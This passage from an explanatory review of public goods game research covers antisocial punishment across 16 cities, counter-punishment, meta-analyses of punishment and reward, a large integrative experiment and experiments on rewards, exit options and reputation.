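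| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 | – |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.4 | – |

The average player could spend up to 1.3 tokens a round on punishing others in Boston, but only 0.3 in Samara, before the group ended up worse off. In Athens and Muscat, punishment didn't raise average contributions, so it only reduced the group's earnings.

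Punishment stopped contributions from declining in all 16 cities, but they ranged from 29 percent of the endowment in Athens to 90 percent in Boston. Punishment raised contributions by a statistically detectable amount in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them. The gap between the most and least cooperative cities was 6.6 tokens without punishment and 12.3 with it.

Punishment of free-riders varied much less between cities than punishment of contributors. Herrmann and colleagues counted a fine as antisocial if the recipient had given at least as much as the punisher. Such fines were rare in some cities, but in others they were as harsh as the fines for people who had given less than the punisher. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. In these cities, fined free-riders also raised their contributions less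 per punishment point, perhaps because they could expect to be fined however much they gave.

Differences between cities could have many causes besides fines, so it also helps to compare groups in the same city. Each extra unit of antisocial punishment in a group was associated with contributions about 1.3 tokens lower in rounds two to ten, and each extra unit of punishment of free-riders with contributions about 0.5 tokens higher.

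### Norms, courts and the direction of cause

Herrmann and colleagues looked for an explanation in the societies the students came from. They measured norms of civic cooperation with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits improperly or dodge fares. They measured the rule of law with an index of confidence in contracts, police and courts. Students from countries with weak civic norms or a weak rule of law punished contributors more. Students from countries with strong civic norms also punished free-riders more harshly, but the rule of law was not significantly associated with how harshly students punished free-riders.

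If Herrmann and colleagues are right, informal fines and formal law support each other, so places without working courts and police, which most need an informal substitute, benefit least from fines.

The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study treats each group of four as an independent observation although the measures of norms and law vary only between countries. There are only 15 countries, and each is represented by a single sample of students except Switzerland, which has two. Countries with strong courts also tend to differ from others in wealth, schooling and much else. Antisocial punishment was strongly correlated with a measure of how individualist a society is, so the data can't isolate the effect of law.

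It is also unclear whether antisocial punishment lowers contributions or low contributions lead to antisocial punishment. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) manipulated the share of cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma and found that high cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. Across countries, antisocial punishment is instead more common where contributions are low, which could be because it drives contributions down. But in the 16 cities, students who would later punish contributors most gave less even in the first round with punishment, before anyone had been fined. Either they already expected contributors to be fined, or some other difference between the cities both lowered contributions and encouraged antisocial punishment.

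The definition of antisocial punishment also matters. Suppose the players give 2, 4, 20 and 20 tokens, and the one who gave 2 fines the one who gave 4. Under Herrmann and colleagues' definition this fine is antisocial, because the recipient gave more than the punisher. But the recipient also gave less than the group's average of 11.5, so the fine falls on a free-rider and might raise contributions. Other researchers judge a fine only by how the recipient's contribution compares with the rest of the group, and call punishment of high contributors "perverse". The *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* redraws the comparison of cities using this definition and tentatively suggests that the conclusion would be similar.

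### Revenge, or a dislike of people who stand out?

Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had fined them, but they could guess that it was someone who had contributed more. Across all the cities, players who had received more punishment in one round imposed more antisocial punishment in the next. Herrmann and colleagues also allowed that some players may resent people who make them look stingy, and that some may want to finish ahead. Each token spent on a fine takes 3 from the recipient, so the punisher gains 2 tokens relative to the recipient, whatever the recipient contributed.

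*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) reanalysed the same data and questioned the emphasis on revenge. Among the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, the link between that punishment and fines received in the previous round was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. It was also significant in five cities where contributions were high and antisocial punishment was rare. But the cities averaged fewer than 18 groups each, so the analysis could easily miss a real effect in any one of them.

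The same paper reports a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa, some of whom played as partners and others among strangers they never met again. Someone who has been fined can't take revenge on a stranger who has left the group, so if revenge were the main motive, strangers should punish contributors less. Strangers punished contributors about as much as partners did, and players who had just been fined did not punish contributors more in either treatment. This is fairly good evidence that players weren't taking revenge on particular people, although an angry player could still take it out on the next contributor they met.

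*Punishment Strategies across Societies* sorted players by whom they fined. Few punished only contributors (3 percent of the partners and 5 percent of the strangers in Haifa). A much larger group, roughly a third in Haifa, gave about half of their endowment and fined both people who gave more than they did and people who gave less. The paper calls these players norm-keepers because they seem to punish anyone who departs from what they consider normal. In Boston, 45 percent of players punished only free-riders, compared with 10 percent in Athens. Norm-keepers made up 10 percent of players in Boston and 55 percent in Athens.

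If this is right, much antisocial punishment enforces a norm of moderate giving. That resembles the evolutionary models in which punishment can stabilise any behaviour, including wasteful behaviour. Across cities, the share of punishers who fined only free-riders also had a correlation of 0.96 with how much students earned with punishment compared with without it.

Part of this pattern comes from how the paper classifies people. A player who gives all 20 tokens can't fine anybody for giving more, so players had fewer chances to be classed as norm-keepers in Boston, where the average contribution was 18, than in Athens. Some of the paper's figures also fit revenge. In Zurich, punishing only contributors was 14 percentage points more common among players who had been fined in the previous round than among those who hadn't. Both motives probably play a part, in proportions that vary from place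 to place.

The reanalysis also found that punishment increased contributions mostly among people already inclined to contribute, and mainly at the start of the first round, before anyone had been fined. This agrees with the immediate jump in contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. It suggests that the possibility of fines reassures conditional cooperators that others will contribute too, and this reassurance costs the group nothing. The fines themselves seem to have done less to raise contributions from the players who gave least.

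### Retaliation

When punishers are anonymous, the players they fine can only guess whom to retaliate against. In 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis tested the effect of direct retaliation by adding a third stage to each round, in which players who had just been fined could pay to reduce the earnings of those who had fined them. Economists call this counter-punishment.

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, summarise findings by Nikiforakis and others that people hold back from punishing because they fear counter-punishment, and that punishment then does little to improve cooperation. If a free-rider responds to a 12-token fine with one of the same size, the group loses 32 tokens instead of 16, and the free-rider then has to contribute an extra 53 tokens over the remaining rounds for the group to break even.

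Counter-punishment could still help cooperation by protecting contributors, if people directed it mainly at antisocial punishers. Kamei and Tabero tested whether it does, with 336 students in York. Groups of four decision-makers stayed together for 15 rounds, with 20 points each, a = 0.4 and a ratio of 3 to 1 for both fines and counter-fines. In some groups each decision-maker was one person, and in others it was a team of three who chatted online for a minute before each decision.

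In the first punishment stage, players mostly targeted free-riders, taking an average of 1.8 points from those who had given less than the group average and 0.4 from the rest. In the next stage, people who had punished free-riders lost an average of 1.9 points to counter-punishment. People who had punished contributors lost 2.6, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so those who enforce cooperation can't count on better treatment than those who undermine it.

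Contributions and earnings were both somewhat higher than in the groups without any punishment, but neither difference was significant. With only 10 to 12 groups in each condition, Kamei and Tabero could have missed a modest benefit, but not one as large as the near doubling of contributions in Boston. Fifteen rounds were probably enough, since fines had raised contributions in Boston within ten.

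Retaliation doesn't always destroy the gains from punishment, but it makes them smaller and less certain. Rockenbach and Wolff cite a 2011 experiment by Andreas Nicklisch and Irenaeus Wolff in which players could retaliate, and average earnings still settled about a third of the way from what a group earns with no contributions to what it earns with full contributions. In the four-player example that would be 24 tokens each, which is more than groups without punishment usually earn by the end.

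Kamei and Tabero had two coders read every team chat and mark the reasons people gave for punishing. Teams were more likely to punish others when someone pointed out a low contribution, expressed anger or said they would enjoy punishing. The only kind of reason that predicted counter-punishment was an emotional reaction to being punished. A minute's discussion reduced counter-punishment only slightly, with teams taking an average of 1.7 points from those who had punished free-riders, compared with 1.9 among individuals.

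## Pooled evidence: meta-analyses and one experiment with 360 conditions

Fines nearly doubled contributions among students in Boston and slightly lowered them in Athens. Fines left groups richer after 50 rounds but often poorer after ten. Some of this variation is due to chance, because many experiments compare about ten groups with ten others, and one quarrelsome group can shift an average. The rest comes from differences between the experiments, such as who plays, with whom, for how many rounds and at what punishment ratio. Experimenters usually vary one of these features and hold the others fixed.

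A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Pooling averages out much of the random variation and lets researchers compare experiments with and without a particular feature. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned the features at random. If experiments with lasting groups tend to come from particular countries, for example, researchers can't easily separate the effect of lasting groups from the effect of country.

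### Punishment and reward in 187 comparisons

In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) collected 187 comparisons between a game with punishment or reward and a similar game without it. Most involved public goods games, and 37 were unpublished. To put the results on one scale, they divided the difference in average cooperation by the standard deviation, which measures how much cooperation varies within each version of the game.

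The average effect was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for reward. If cooperation followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.70 would mean that the average player with punishment was more cooperative than 76 percent of players without it. The difference between punishment and reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but only 33 of the comparisons involved rewards, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

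| Kind of experiment | Effect of punishment | Effect of reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The incentive costs the giver something | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| The incentive is free to give | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Several rounds in the same group | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Several rounds, new group each time | 0.62 | – |
| One round only | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Punishment worked better in groups that stayed together. Among experiments that followed Fehr and Gächter's design, the effect was 1.02 for partners and 0.37 for strangers. Balliet and colleagues argue that learning from fines can't be the whole explanation, because strangers are fined too and should learn just as much. Partners have a reputation in the group to protect, and they can work out what the other members expect.

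The effect of cost is more surprising, since people buy less punishment when its price rises. Balliet and colleagues suggest that someone who pays to punish seems to care more sincerely about the group, or that paying makes people more careful about whom they punish. But in these experiments the costly incentives came mostly from other players and the free ones mostly from the experimenter, often in single-round games, some of them with imaginary money. Cost still mattered after Balliet and colleagues controlled for the number of rounds, real payment and several other features (p = 0.04), but all the features together explained only 11 percent of the variation in results. An experiment that varied only the cost would be better evidence.

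### Trust in 18 societies

In the 16-city experiment, punishment worked poorly where students punished contributors. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) asked whether trust could explain why punishment works better in some societies than in others. They used 83 effect sizes from experiments with Fehr and Gächter's design, covering 7,361 participants in 18 societies. The average effect of punishment was 0.77.

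Punishment could in theory help most where trust is low, because people there expect free-riding unless something deters it, while people in trusting societies contribute anyway. It could also help most where trust is high, because people there agree that free-riding is wrong and see a punisher as defending the group. Fined free-riders might then feel guilty and contribute, instead of getting angry and retaliating.

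Balliet and Van Lange measured trust by the share of people in international surveys who think that most people can be trusted, adjusted to the age of the students. Punishment raised contributions more in high-trust societies. Trust alone explained 11 percent of the variation in results, and trust combined with group size, the number of rounds and the type of matching explained 38 percent. This association remained when they also controlled for national wealth, democracy and norms of civic cooperation.

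| Country | Young people who trust others | Average effect of punishment | Number of effect sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | 83% | 1.12 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 62% | 1.04 | 10 |
| Saudi Arabia | 53% | −0.15 | 1 |
| United States | 30% | 0.81 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 0.70 | 15 |
| Russia | 28% | 0.03 | 7 |
| Israel | 25% | 1.03 | 4 |
| Turkey | 4% | 0.33 | 1 |

Trust clearly does not explain all the differences between countries. Punishment worked in the United States and Britain but not in Russia, although the three had almost the same level of trust. Russia's low figure is partly due to study design, because six of its seven results come from single-round games, where punishment has a weaker effect everywhere. The only repeated game there had an effect of 0.39. But design does not explain the whole gap, since similar single-round games had effects of about 0.3 in Switzerland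 and roughly zero in Russia.

The result also gives less independent support to the 16-city study than it seems to. Twelve of the 18 societies contributed a single effect size, and ten of those twelve come from the 16-city experiment itself. The analysis has 69 data points, after Balliet and Van Lange averaged results that shared a control group, but only 18 different values of trust. As they point out, trust may make fines work, or a history of effective enforcement may make people trusting. The surveys can't show which explanation is right.

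### The experiments nobody published

Pooled averages are too high if researchers don't publish unsuccessful experiments. A common check is to compare small and large experiments. A small experiment needs a big effect to reach statistical significance, so if unsuccessful experiments go unpublished, the published small ones will show larger effects than the large ones.

Both meta-analyses found larger effects in smaller experiments. Balliet and Van Lange then used trim and fill, a method that adds imaginary studies until the small experiments scatter evenly around the average. It added 12 studies with low effects, which reduced the average from 0.77 to 0.57. In the earlier meta-analysis by Balliet and colleagues, the same method added 11 studies with high effects and raised the average from 0.70 to 0.81, although the two meta-analyses shared many experiments. That increase is hard to reconcile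 with small experiments having larger effects, so 0.57 is the safer estimate.

That correction may be misleading, because some of the largest experiments had weak effects for other reasons. Examples are Egas and Riedl's games among strangers, with over 300 people in each comparison, and the single-round games in Russia. Even if the correction is right, an effect of 0.57 is still substantial, so missing studies are unlikely to account for the whole effect of punishment on contributions.

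### Sanctions and communication

Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and cooperation*, pooled six decades of research on public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas. They compared 2,340 average cooperation rates, from 229,528 participants, across studies. They also pooled 909 effects from studies that varied a feature within the study, which avoids much of the confounding. In both analyses, sanctions (punishment or reward) and letting players communicate raised cooperation most.

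The details are in the *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation*. In one version of the analysis, sanctions would raise cooperation from 50 percent to about 61 percent, and communication to about 63 percent. All the variables Jin and colleagues measured, including features of the games and the players, together explained only about an eighth of the variation between studies.

Punishment on its own had an average effect on cooperation of 0.60 across 214 comparisons in 91 studies. But results vary widely, and 95 percent of new ones should fall between −0.64 and 1.84. If results follow a bell curve, roughly one new experiment in six would find that punishment lowers cooperation.

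Jin and colleagues looked at sanctions and communication separately and did not test whether players use fines better when they can talk. All three meta-analyses measured cooperation, not earnings. Balliet and colleagues state that an incentive can raise cooperation and still be a very inefficient solution.

### Fourteen features at once

*Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports an experiment on when punishment leaves a group better off. The experiment was on the scale of a meta-analysis, with 7,100 participants making 147,618 decisions about contributing, punishing and rewarding. The 2025 preprint, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, describes the 14 features that were varied.

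| Feature | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Group size | 2 to 20 players |
| Length | 1 to 30 rounds |
| Marginal per capita return | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contributions | any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where each player's coins start | own account (opt-in), or the fund (opt-out) |
| Chat window | yes or no |
| Others' earnings visible | yes or no |
| Names of punishers and rewarders visible | yes or no |
| Number of rounds known | yes or no |
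| Punishment possible | yes or no |
| Price of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Loss to the target per coin spent punishing | 1 to 4 coins |
| Reward possible | yes or no |
| Gain to the target per coin spent rewarding | 0.5 to 1.5 coins |

Alsobay and colleagues paired games that were identical except that only one allowed punishment. In an exploratory wave, they spread 320 conditions evenly over the possible combinations of game settings and generally ran each with a single group. This tested many combinations, but each result is noisy. They then drew 20 new pairs at random, preregistered them, and ran each of these 40 conditions with 8 to 12 groups, bringing the total to 360 conditions.

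The games took place online, and players received 20 coins a round, worth just under 7 US cents. Fines therefore cost very little in absolute terms, as they did in the laboratory.

### More contributions, lower earnings

Ordinary efficiency is hard to compare across games. In the four-player example, a group in which nobody contributes scores 62.5 percent. If the fund multiplied contributions by 4 instead of 1.6, the same group would score 25 percent.

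Alsobay and colleagues therefore used normalized efficiency, a scale on which a group scores 0 if it earns what it would with no contributions and 1 if it earns what it would with full contributions and no fines. In the four-player example, a group that earns 104 tokens scores 0.5. A 12-token fine at a ratio of 3 to 1 costs the group 16 tokens in total, which lowers its score for that round by a third of a point. A group can score below 0 if it contributes little and fines a lot, or above 1 if its members exchange rewards that are worth more than they cost. In one game, 15 players used the chat to agree to spend all their coins rewarding one another, and Alsobay and colleagues excluded the game as an outlier because the group's score was so high.

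| | Exploratory wave | Preregistered wave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributions without punishment | 73% | 74% |
| Contributions with punishment | 80% | 82% |
| Normalized efficiency without punishment | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Normalized efficiency with punishment | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Number of groups | 335 | 417 |

In both waves, punishment raised average contributions but average earnings fell. The fall in earnings was statistically significant in the exploratory wave (p = 0.005) and just short of significance in the preregistered one (p = 0.056).

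Without fines or rewards, normalized efficiency equals the share of the endowment that players contribute. The extra contributions should therefore have raised it by about 0.07 in the exploratory wave and 0.08 in the preregistered one. It fell by 0.08 and 0.04 instead, so fines must have lowered it by roughly 0.15 and 0.12, or about 2 and 1.5 times the gain from the extra contributions. This calculation is rough because it ignores any change in rewards.

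Punishment had less room to raise contributions here than in many earlier experiments because players already gave nearly three quarters of their coins without it. Players in Fehr and Gächter's partner groups gave 7.5 of their 20 tokens without punishment. About half of the new games had a chat window, and in about half the coins started in the fund. Both features may have encouraged contributions.

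### A 43 percent gain and a 44 percent loss

The effect of punishment varied widely around this average. Alsobay and colleagues estimated the variation in the exploratory wave by sorting similar games into 20 clusters. In the best cluster, punishment raised normalized efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80, a gain of 43 percent. In the worst, it cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44, a loss of 44 percent. In the preregistered wave, the worst case was similar, a fall from 0.72 to 0.40, but the best case was a smaller gain, from 0.63 to 0.81, or 29 percent.

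These extremes probably overstate the true range, since chance tends to exaggerate the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that about a third of the variation between settings reflected real differences in the effect of punishment (34 percent in one wave and 37 percent in the other). Chance is still unlikely to explain all the differences, because the tests on both waves combined were significant. Punishment lowered estimated efficiency in 15 of the 20 exploratory clusters, though often by less than the margin of error.

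### Predicting where punishment pays

If the differences between settings are real, it should be possible to predict them. Alsobay and colleagues trained several statistical models on 150 pairs of games from the exploratory wave. The best was an elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero so that it fits less noise. It also allowed for interactions between any two features. For each of the 20 preregistered pairs, the model predicted group earnings with punishment from the game's features and the group earnings without punishment.

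They gave the same task to 53 academics and 500 members of the public. Six of the academics had published on public goods games, and most of the others were social scientists. Each forecast was scored by the share of variation it explained, with 0 meaning no better than always guessing the average from the exploratory wave. The model scored 0.53, the academics' average forecast 0.02 and the public's 0.05. None of the 553 people beat the model.

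The comparison is a little unfair to the people. The model had learned from 150 pairs of games played on the same website, while the forecasters had a description of each game and spent about half a minute on each prediction. The best member of the public came very close to the model. With only 20 games to predict, the model's lead over the academics' average was at the edge of statistical significance. The result does show that, after 25 years of research, these academics could not say in which games fines would raise earnings, while a fairly simple model could learn to do this in part from suitable data.

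### Talking matters most

To see which features the model's predictions depended on, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled one feature at a time among the 20 test games and measured how much the error increased. Shuffling whether players could chat increased it by 60 percent. The next largest increases came from shuffling whether coins started in the fund (18 percent), whether players had to contribute all or nothing, and the length of the game (11.5 percent), in that order. Communication ranked first in all five models they tried, but the order of the other features varied, so the lower ranks are uncertain. They did not preregister this part of the analysis.

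Chat raised the predicted earnings of groups with punishment in all cases. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players use chat to agree on how much everyone should give and who will punish, so that free-riders don't receive three fines when one would be enough. Such coordination would also help with the second-order free-rider problem. The experiment did not test these explanations.

Some of the importance of communication may have little to do with punishment. Jin and colleagues found that chat makes people cooperate more even without fines. The model could partly adjust for this, because its inputs included the outcome of each game without punishment. But in the exploratory wave that outcome usually came from a single group, which is a noisy measure of how cooperative such games are. The model would then also use chat as a sign that a game was generally cooperative.

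The effects of other features depended on the rest of the game. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk, and the benefit was smaller if they could see one another's earnings. People who see free-riders or non-punishers earning more may lose the will to punish, or they may fear retaliation. The 50-round laboratory experiment found large gains from punishment without a chat window, which seems to contradict the finding that longer games help only when players can talk. However, no game in the new experiment lasted longer than 30 rounds, and most of its players gave generously from the start, so there was less for a long game to add.

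Starting the coins in the fund improved the results of punishment when players could withdraw any amount, but worsened them when players had to leave or take everything. Alsobay and colleagues describe this as surprising, and it needs a separate experiment before anyone relies on it.

### Does the punishment ratio matter?

Shuffling the punishment ratio hardly changed the model's error. This seems to conflict with experiments that varied only the ratio. The effect of punishment on contributions ranged from −0.09 to 0.50 across the four versions of Egas and Riedl's experiment, and from 0.50 to 2.24 in a similar experiment by Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann.

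Alsobay and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the mechanics of fining matter less than the setting, such as whether players can talk. Balliet and colleagues' meta-analysis gives this some support, since the average effect was similar across fine-to-cost ratios, at 0.87 for 1 to 1, 0.76 for 2 to 1, 0.84 for 3 to 1 and 0.90 for 4 to 1. But 49 of the 65 studies used 3 to 1, so the other averages rest on only four to seven studies each, and those studies differed in many other ways.

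The other explanation is that the model fitted noise. The pattern it found for the ratio in the exploratory games may have held only for those particular groups, and a wrong estimate would not improve predictions even if the ratio has a real effect. This is quite plausible with 150 pairs and so many combinations of features. A test on 20 games could also miss a modest effect.

The findings also need not conflict because the single-factor experiments found that the ratio affects *contributions*, while the model was predicting *earnings*. In Egas and Riedl's experiment, fines that cost the punisher little and the target a lot kept contributions up but left earnings at their lowest. If the extra contributions and the extra losses roughly cancel out, the ratio will be a poor predictor of whether a group ends up richer, however much it changes what people give. Alsobay and colleagues conclude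 that the cost and impact of punishment have negligible effects, but their test can't establish that much.

### Who took part

The players came from two online panels, 6,496 from Prolific and 604 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Those from Prolific lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Using similar participants makes it easier to attribute differences in results to the features of the games, but the experiment could not test for differences between societies, such as the high rates of antisocial punishment in Athens and Muscat. Alsobay and colleagues expect that both their model and the human forecasters would predict less accurately if the population varied as well as the game.

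## Laboratory tests of reward and reputation

Fines can raise contributions and still leave a group poorer. A reward adds to the recipient's earnings, so it might raise contributions as much without that loss.

Oliver pointed out that rewards cost less than fines when few people contribute but more when most do. It would therefore make sense to start with rewards and switch to fines later. *First carrot, then stick* models an institution that divides its budget this way.

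### A model that moves from rewards to fines

Hilbe and Sigmund (2010), in *Incentives and opportunism*, asked whether a population with nobody in charge would make the same switch. In their model, people meet in random pairs of a donor and a recipient. In the main numerical example, the donor can pay 1 to give the recipient 4. The recipient can then pay 2 to give 2 to a donor who helped, pay 2 to take 2 from a donor who refused, or do nothing.

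With probability μ, a donor knows from experience or gossip whether the recipient rewards help or fines refusal, and helps only if the recipient does at least one of these. Otherwise, the donor follows a default, which is either to refuse or to help. If μ is 0.3, recipients earn the following on average.

| The recipient | When donors refuse by default | When donors help by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
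| does nothing | 0 | 2.8 |
| rewards help | 0.6 | 2 |
| fines refusals | −0.2 | 4 |

When donors refuse by default, only rewarders gain an advantage, because they spend nothing until somebody helps, and so they spread. Donors then do better by helping by default, since an unknown recipient probably gives rewards and a reward of 2 is more than the cost of 1. Once donors help by default, rewarders must pay for every act of help, while punishers, who fine refusals, have nobody to fine. Punishers therefore replace rewarders, and the population settles into helping unless people know they can refuse without being fined.

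Without rewards, punishers can start to spread among donors who refuse by default only if μ is above one third. Rewards matter most when people know little about each other. With μ at zero, a population of 100 needed about 500 random changes of strategy to escape from general refusal with rewards, and almost 500,000 without them. In *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, rewarders also take over first and punishers then replace them, but in larger groups where people can stay out of the game or pay into a common pool.

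In Hilbe and Sigmund's model, however, players interact in pairs, so a punisher keeps the whole benefit of being known as one. In a group, second-order free-riders would share that benefit. The model also leaves out responses to rewards and fines, so nobody rewards a rewarder or takes revenge on a punisher.

### Rewards that only move money

Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, compared fines and rewards among 144 students at Indiana University. Groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds. Each round, players had six tokens worth 10 cents each, and every token they put into the fund paid 5 cents to each member (a = 0.5). From round 11, players received six extra tokens a round, which they could keep or spend on their groupmates. Some groups could only fine, some could only reward, and some could do both. Each token spent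 took 10 cents from a groupmate or gave them 10 cents, so a reward transferred money without adding to the group's total. The remaining groups received the extra money but could not fine or reward.

The averages below come from the data that Sefton and colleagues list for each group.

| Rounds 11 to 20 | Average contribution | Contribution in round 20 | Earnings as a share of the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
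| Neither | 43% | 31% | 81% |
| Fines | 59% | 51% | 70% |
| Rewards | 59% | 20% | 86% |
| Both | 73% | 64% | 87% |

Rewards and fines raised average contributions by the same amount, but spending on rewards fell from 41 percent of players' extra tokens in round 11 to 3 percent in round 20. Contributions in groups with rewards alone fell steeply from round 17 and ended below those of groups with no incentives. Groups with both tools contributed the most on average. With nine groups in each condition, theirs was the only increase statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They used rewards heavily at first and spent about a tenth of their extra tokens on fines at the start and the end.

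Players gave fewer rewards over time, even though rewards raised contributions. Sefton and colleagues estimated that a player who received a one-token reward contributed about one token more in the next round, while a one-token fine added only a tenth of a token. But a reward cost the giver 10 cents, and the extra token in the fund returned only 5 cents to the giver. The screens also listed contributions in random order and hid who had rewarded whom, so a rewarder couldn't expect anything in return from the person they rewarded.

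### Rewards that create value

*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* reports that the economists Vyrastekova and van Soest found that rewards helped only when the recipient gained more than the giver paid. It also notes that rewarders were anonymous in that experiment and in Sefton and colleagues', which removed much of the reason to reward anyone.

In *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*, Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) changed both conditions. They had 192 students in Boston play the usual four-player game for 50 rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. Players kept the same identification number throughout and saw what each groupmate had contributed and done to them. After contributing, players in some groups could pay 4 tokens to take 12 from a groupmate, in others they could pay 4 to give a groupmate 12,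 and in others they could do either.

Contributions fell in groups that could neither fine nor reward. They stayed high in groups that could only fine, and rose in groups that could reward, with or without fines. Groups that could reward also earned much more. The poorest group that could only reward earned more than the richest group that could only fine.

Much of this difference in earnings follows from the payoffs. Two players who reward each other every round each pay 4 tokens and receive 12, a profit of 8. Doing this with all three groupmates earns a player 24 tokens a round, twice what each player gains when the whole group moves from no contributions to full contributions. Players who put nothing in the fund but always exchanged rewards would earn 44 tokens each, against 32 for players who contributed fully and exchanged no rewards. When Rand and colleagues measured earnings as a share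 of the maximum possible in each version, they found no significant difference between fines, rewards and both. The more surprising result is that rewards sustained contributions as well as fines did.

Eight of the 11 groups that could use both tools ended up with full contributions and constant mutual rewards, and fined on 5 percent of occasions or fewer. Groups whose players were more likely to reward good contributors contributed and earned more. Fining low contributors had no detectable link with contributions and was associated with slightly lower earnings. The link with rewards remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for first-round contributions. But this comparison covers only ten groups, and the researchers did not set how generous each group was, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the link.

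Rewards lasted here because players could stop rewarding anyone who didn't return them. Stopping saves a player 4 tokens now, but if the partner stops too, the player loses a profit of 8 in each later round. Continuing is worthwhile if δ, the value of a token next round relative to one now, is at least one third. Players can also discipline free-riders by withholding rewards. A free-rider gains 12 tokens by keeping 20, but loses 36 if all three groupmates withhold their rewards. Withholding a reward saves each groupmate 4 tokens, whereas a fine would cost 4. However, the free-rider may withhold rewards too, ending a profitable exchange.

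Hilbe and Sigmund's model wrongly predicts that players who contribute and fine free-riders but never reward anyone will take over these groups, since they collect rewards without paying for any. They explain that real players would feel cheated by such a person and stop rewarding them. The model leaves out that people treat rewards as an exchange as well as an incentive.

Such exchanges can also support useless contributions. In the experiments in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, players with fixed identities kept contributing to an inefficient public good when they could reward one another, even though they understood it was inefficient. Rewards were more strongly associated with this behaviour than fines were.

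Rand and colleagues argue that everyday life is full of opportunities for profitable exchange, such as helping a friend move furniture or covering a sick colleague's shift. Neighbours and colleagues do have such opportunities, but strangers who share a public good may have nothing to trade.

The 2025 review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* lists studies that favour reward and others that favour punishment. This fits the pooled experiments, where the effects of the two did not differ significantly. Which works better depends on whether the incentives are permanent. In *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, Lefebvre and Stenger (2020) gave players incentives for a limited time. Monetary fines produced the highest contributions, but the effects of rewards persisted much more strongly after the incentives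 ended.

### When players can leave

People can escape fines if they can leave the group, but they have little reason to avoid rewards. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, tested what happens when people can leave at no cost. They put 144 students in Brescia into groups of six that changed every round. Each player could pay 10 units to give the others 20 units, split equally. In some conditions an outside authority fined each player who did not help 5 units, and in others it gave 5 units to each player who did. Both incentives were smaller than the 10-unit cost, so refusing to help remained the most profitable choice. In half of the conditions, players could sit out a round.

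| The authority's policy | Helped, everyone has to play | Helped, players can leave | Share of maximum earnings, everyone has to play | Share of maximum earnings, players can leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No incentive | 15% | 21% | 58% | 60% |
| Fines | 55% | 45% | 67% | 58% |
| Rewards | 32% | 49% | 59% | 69% |

Fines worked much better than rewards when everyone had to play. When players could leave, rewards did about as well as fines at getting people to help and led to higher earnings, even though the maximum possible earnings in the reward conditions include the reward money. Players left 15 percent of the time under fines and 2 percent of the time under rewards. Under fines, those who had helped least in the opening rounds tended to leave most often, but their leaving did not make the remaining players more helpful.

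Bravo and Squazzoni suggest that combining rewards with a free choice led players to expect more cooperative partners. They did not test this, and each of the six conditions had only 24 players, so some of the differences could be due to who happened to be in each session. The rewards also came from outside the group. Players who had to pay for them might have stopped giving them, as players in Indiana did.

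### Reputation earned in one game and spent in another

A good reputation can act as a reward that nobody has to organise. In direct reciprocity, A helps B and B later helps A. In indirect reciprocity, A helps B and then C, who knows about it, helps A. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity*, sum up indirect reciprocity as "I help you and somebody else helps me".

In *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) used indirect reciprocity to support a public good. Their 114 students played in 19 groups of six under made-up names. In the public goods rounds, each student chose whether to put 2.50 Deutschmarks (DM) into a fund that the experimenters doubled and shared among all six. In the helping rounds, each student could pay DM 2.50 to give another student DM 4, and the recipient could never help the same person back.

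Ten groups alternated between a public goods game and a helping game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public goods rounds, then eight helping rounds. Contributions declined as usual in those nine groups but stayed high in the groups that alternated, which also earned significantly more from the fund. Students who had just refused to contribute were more likely to be refused help in the next round.

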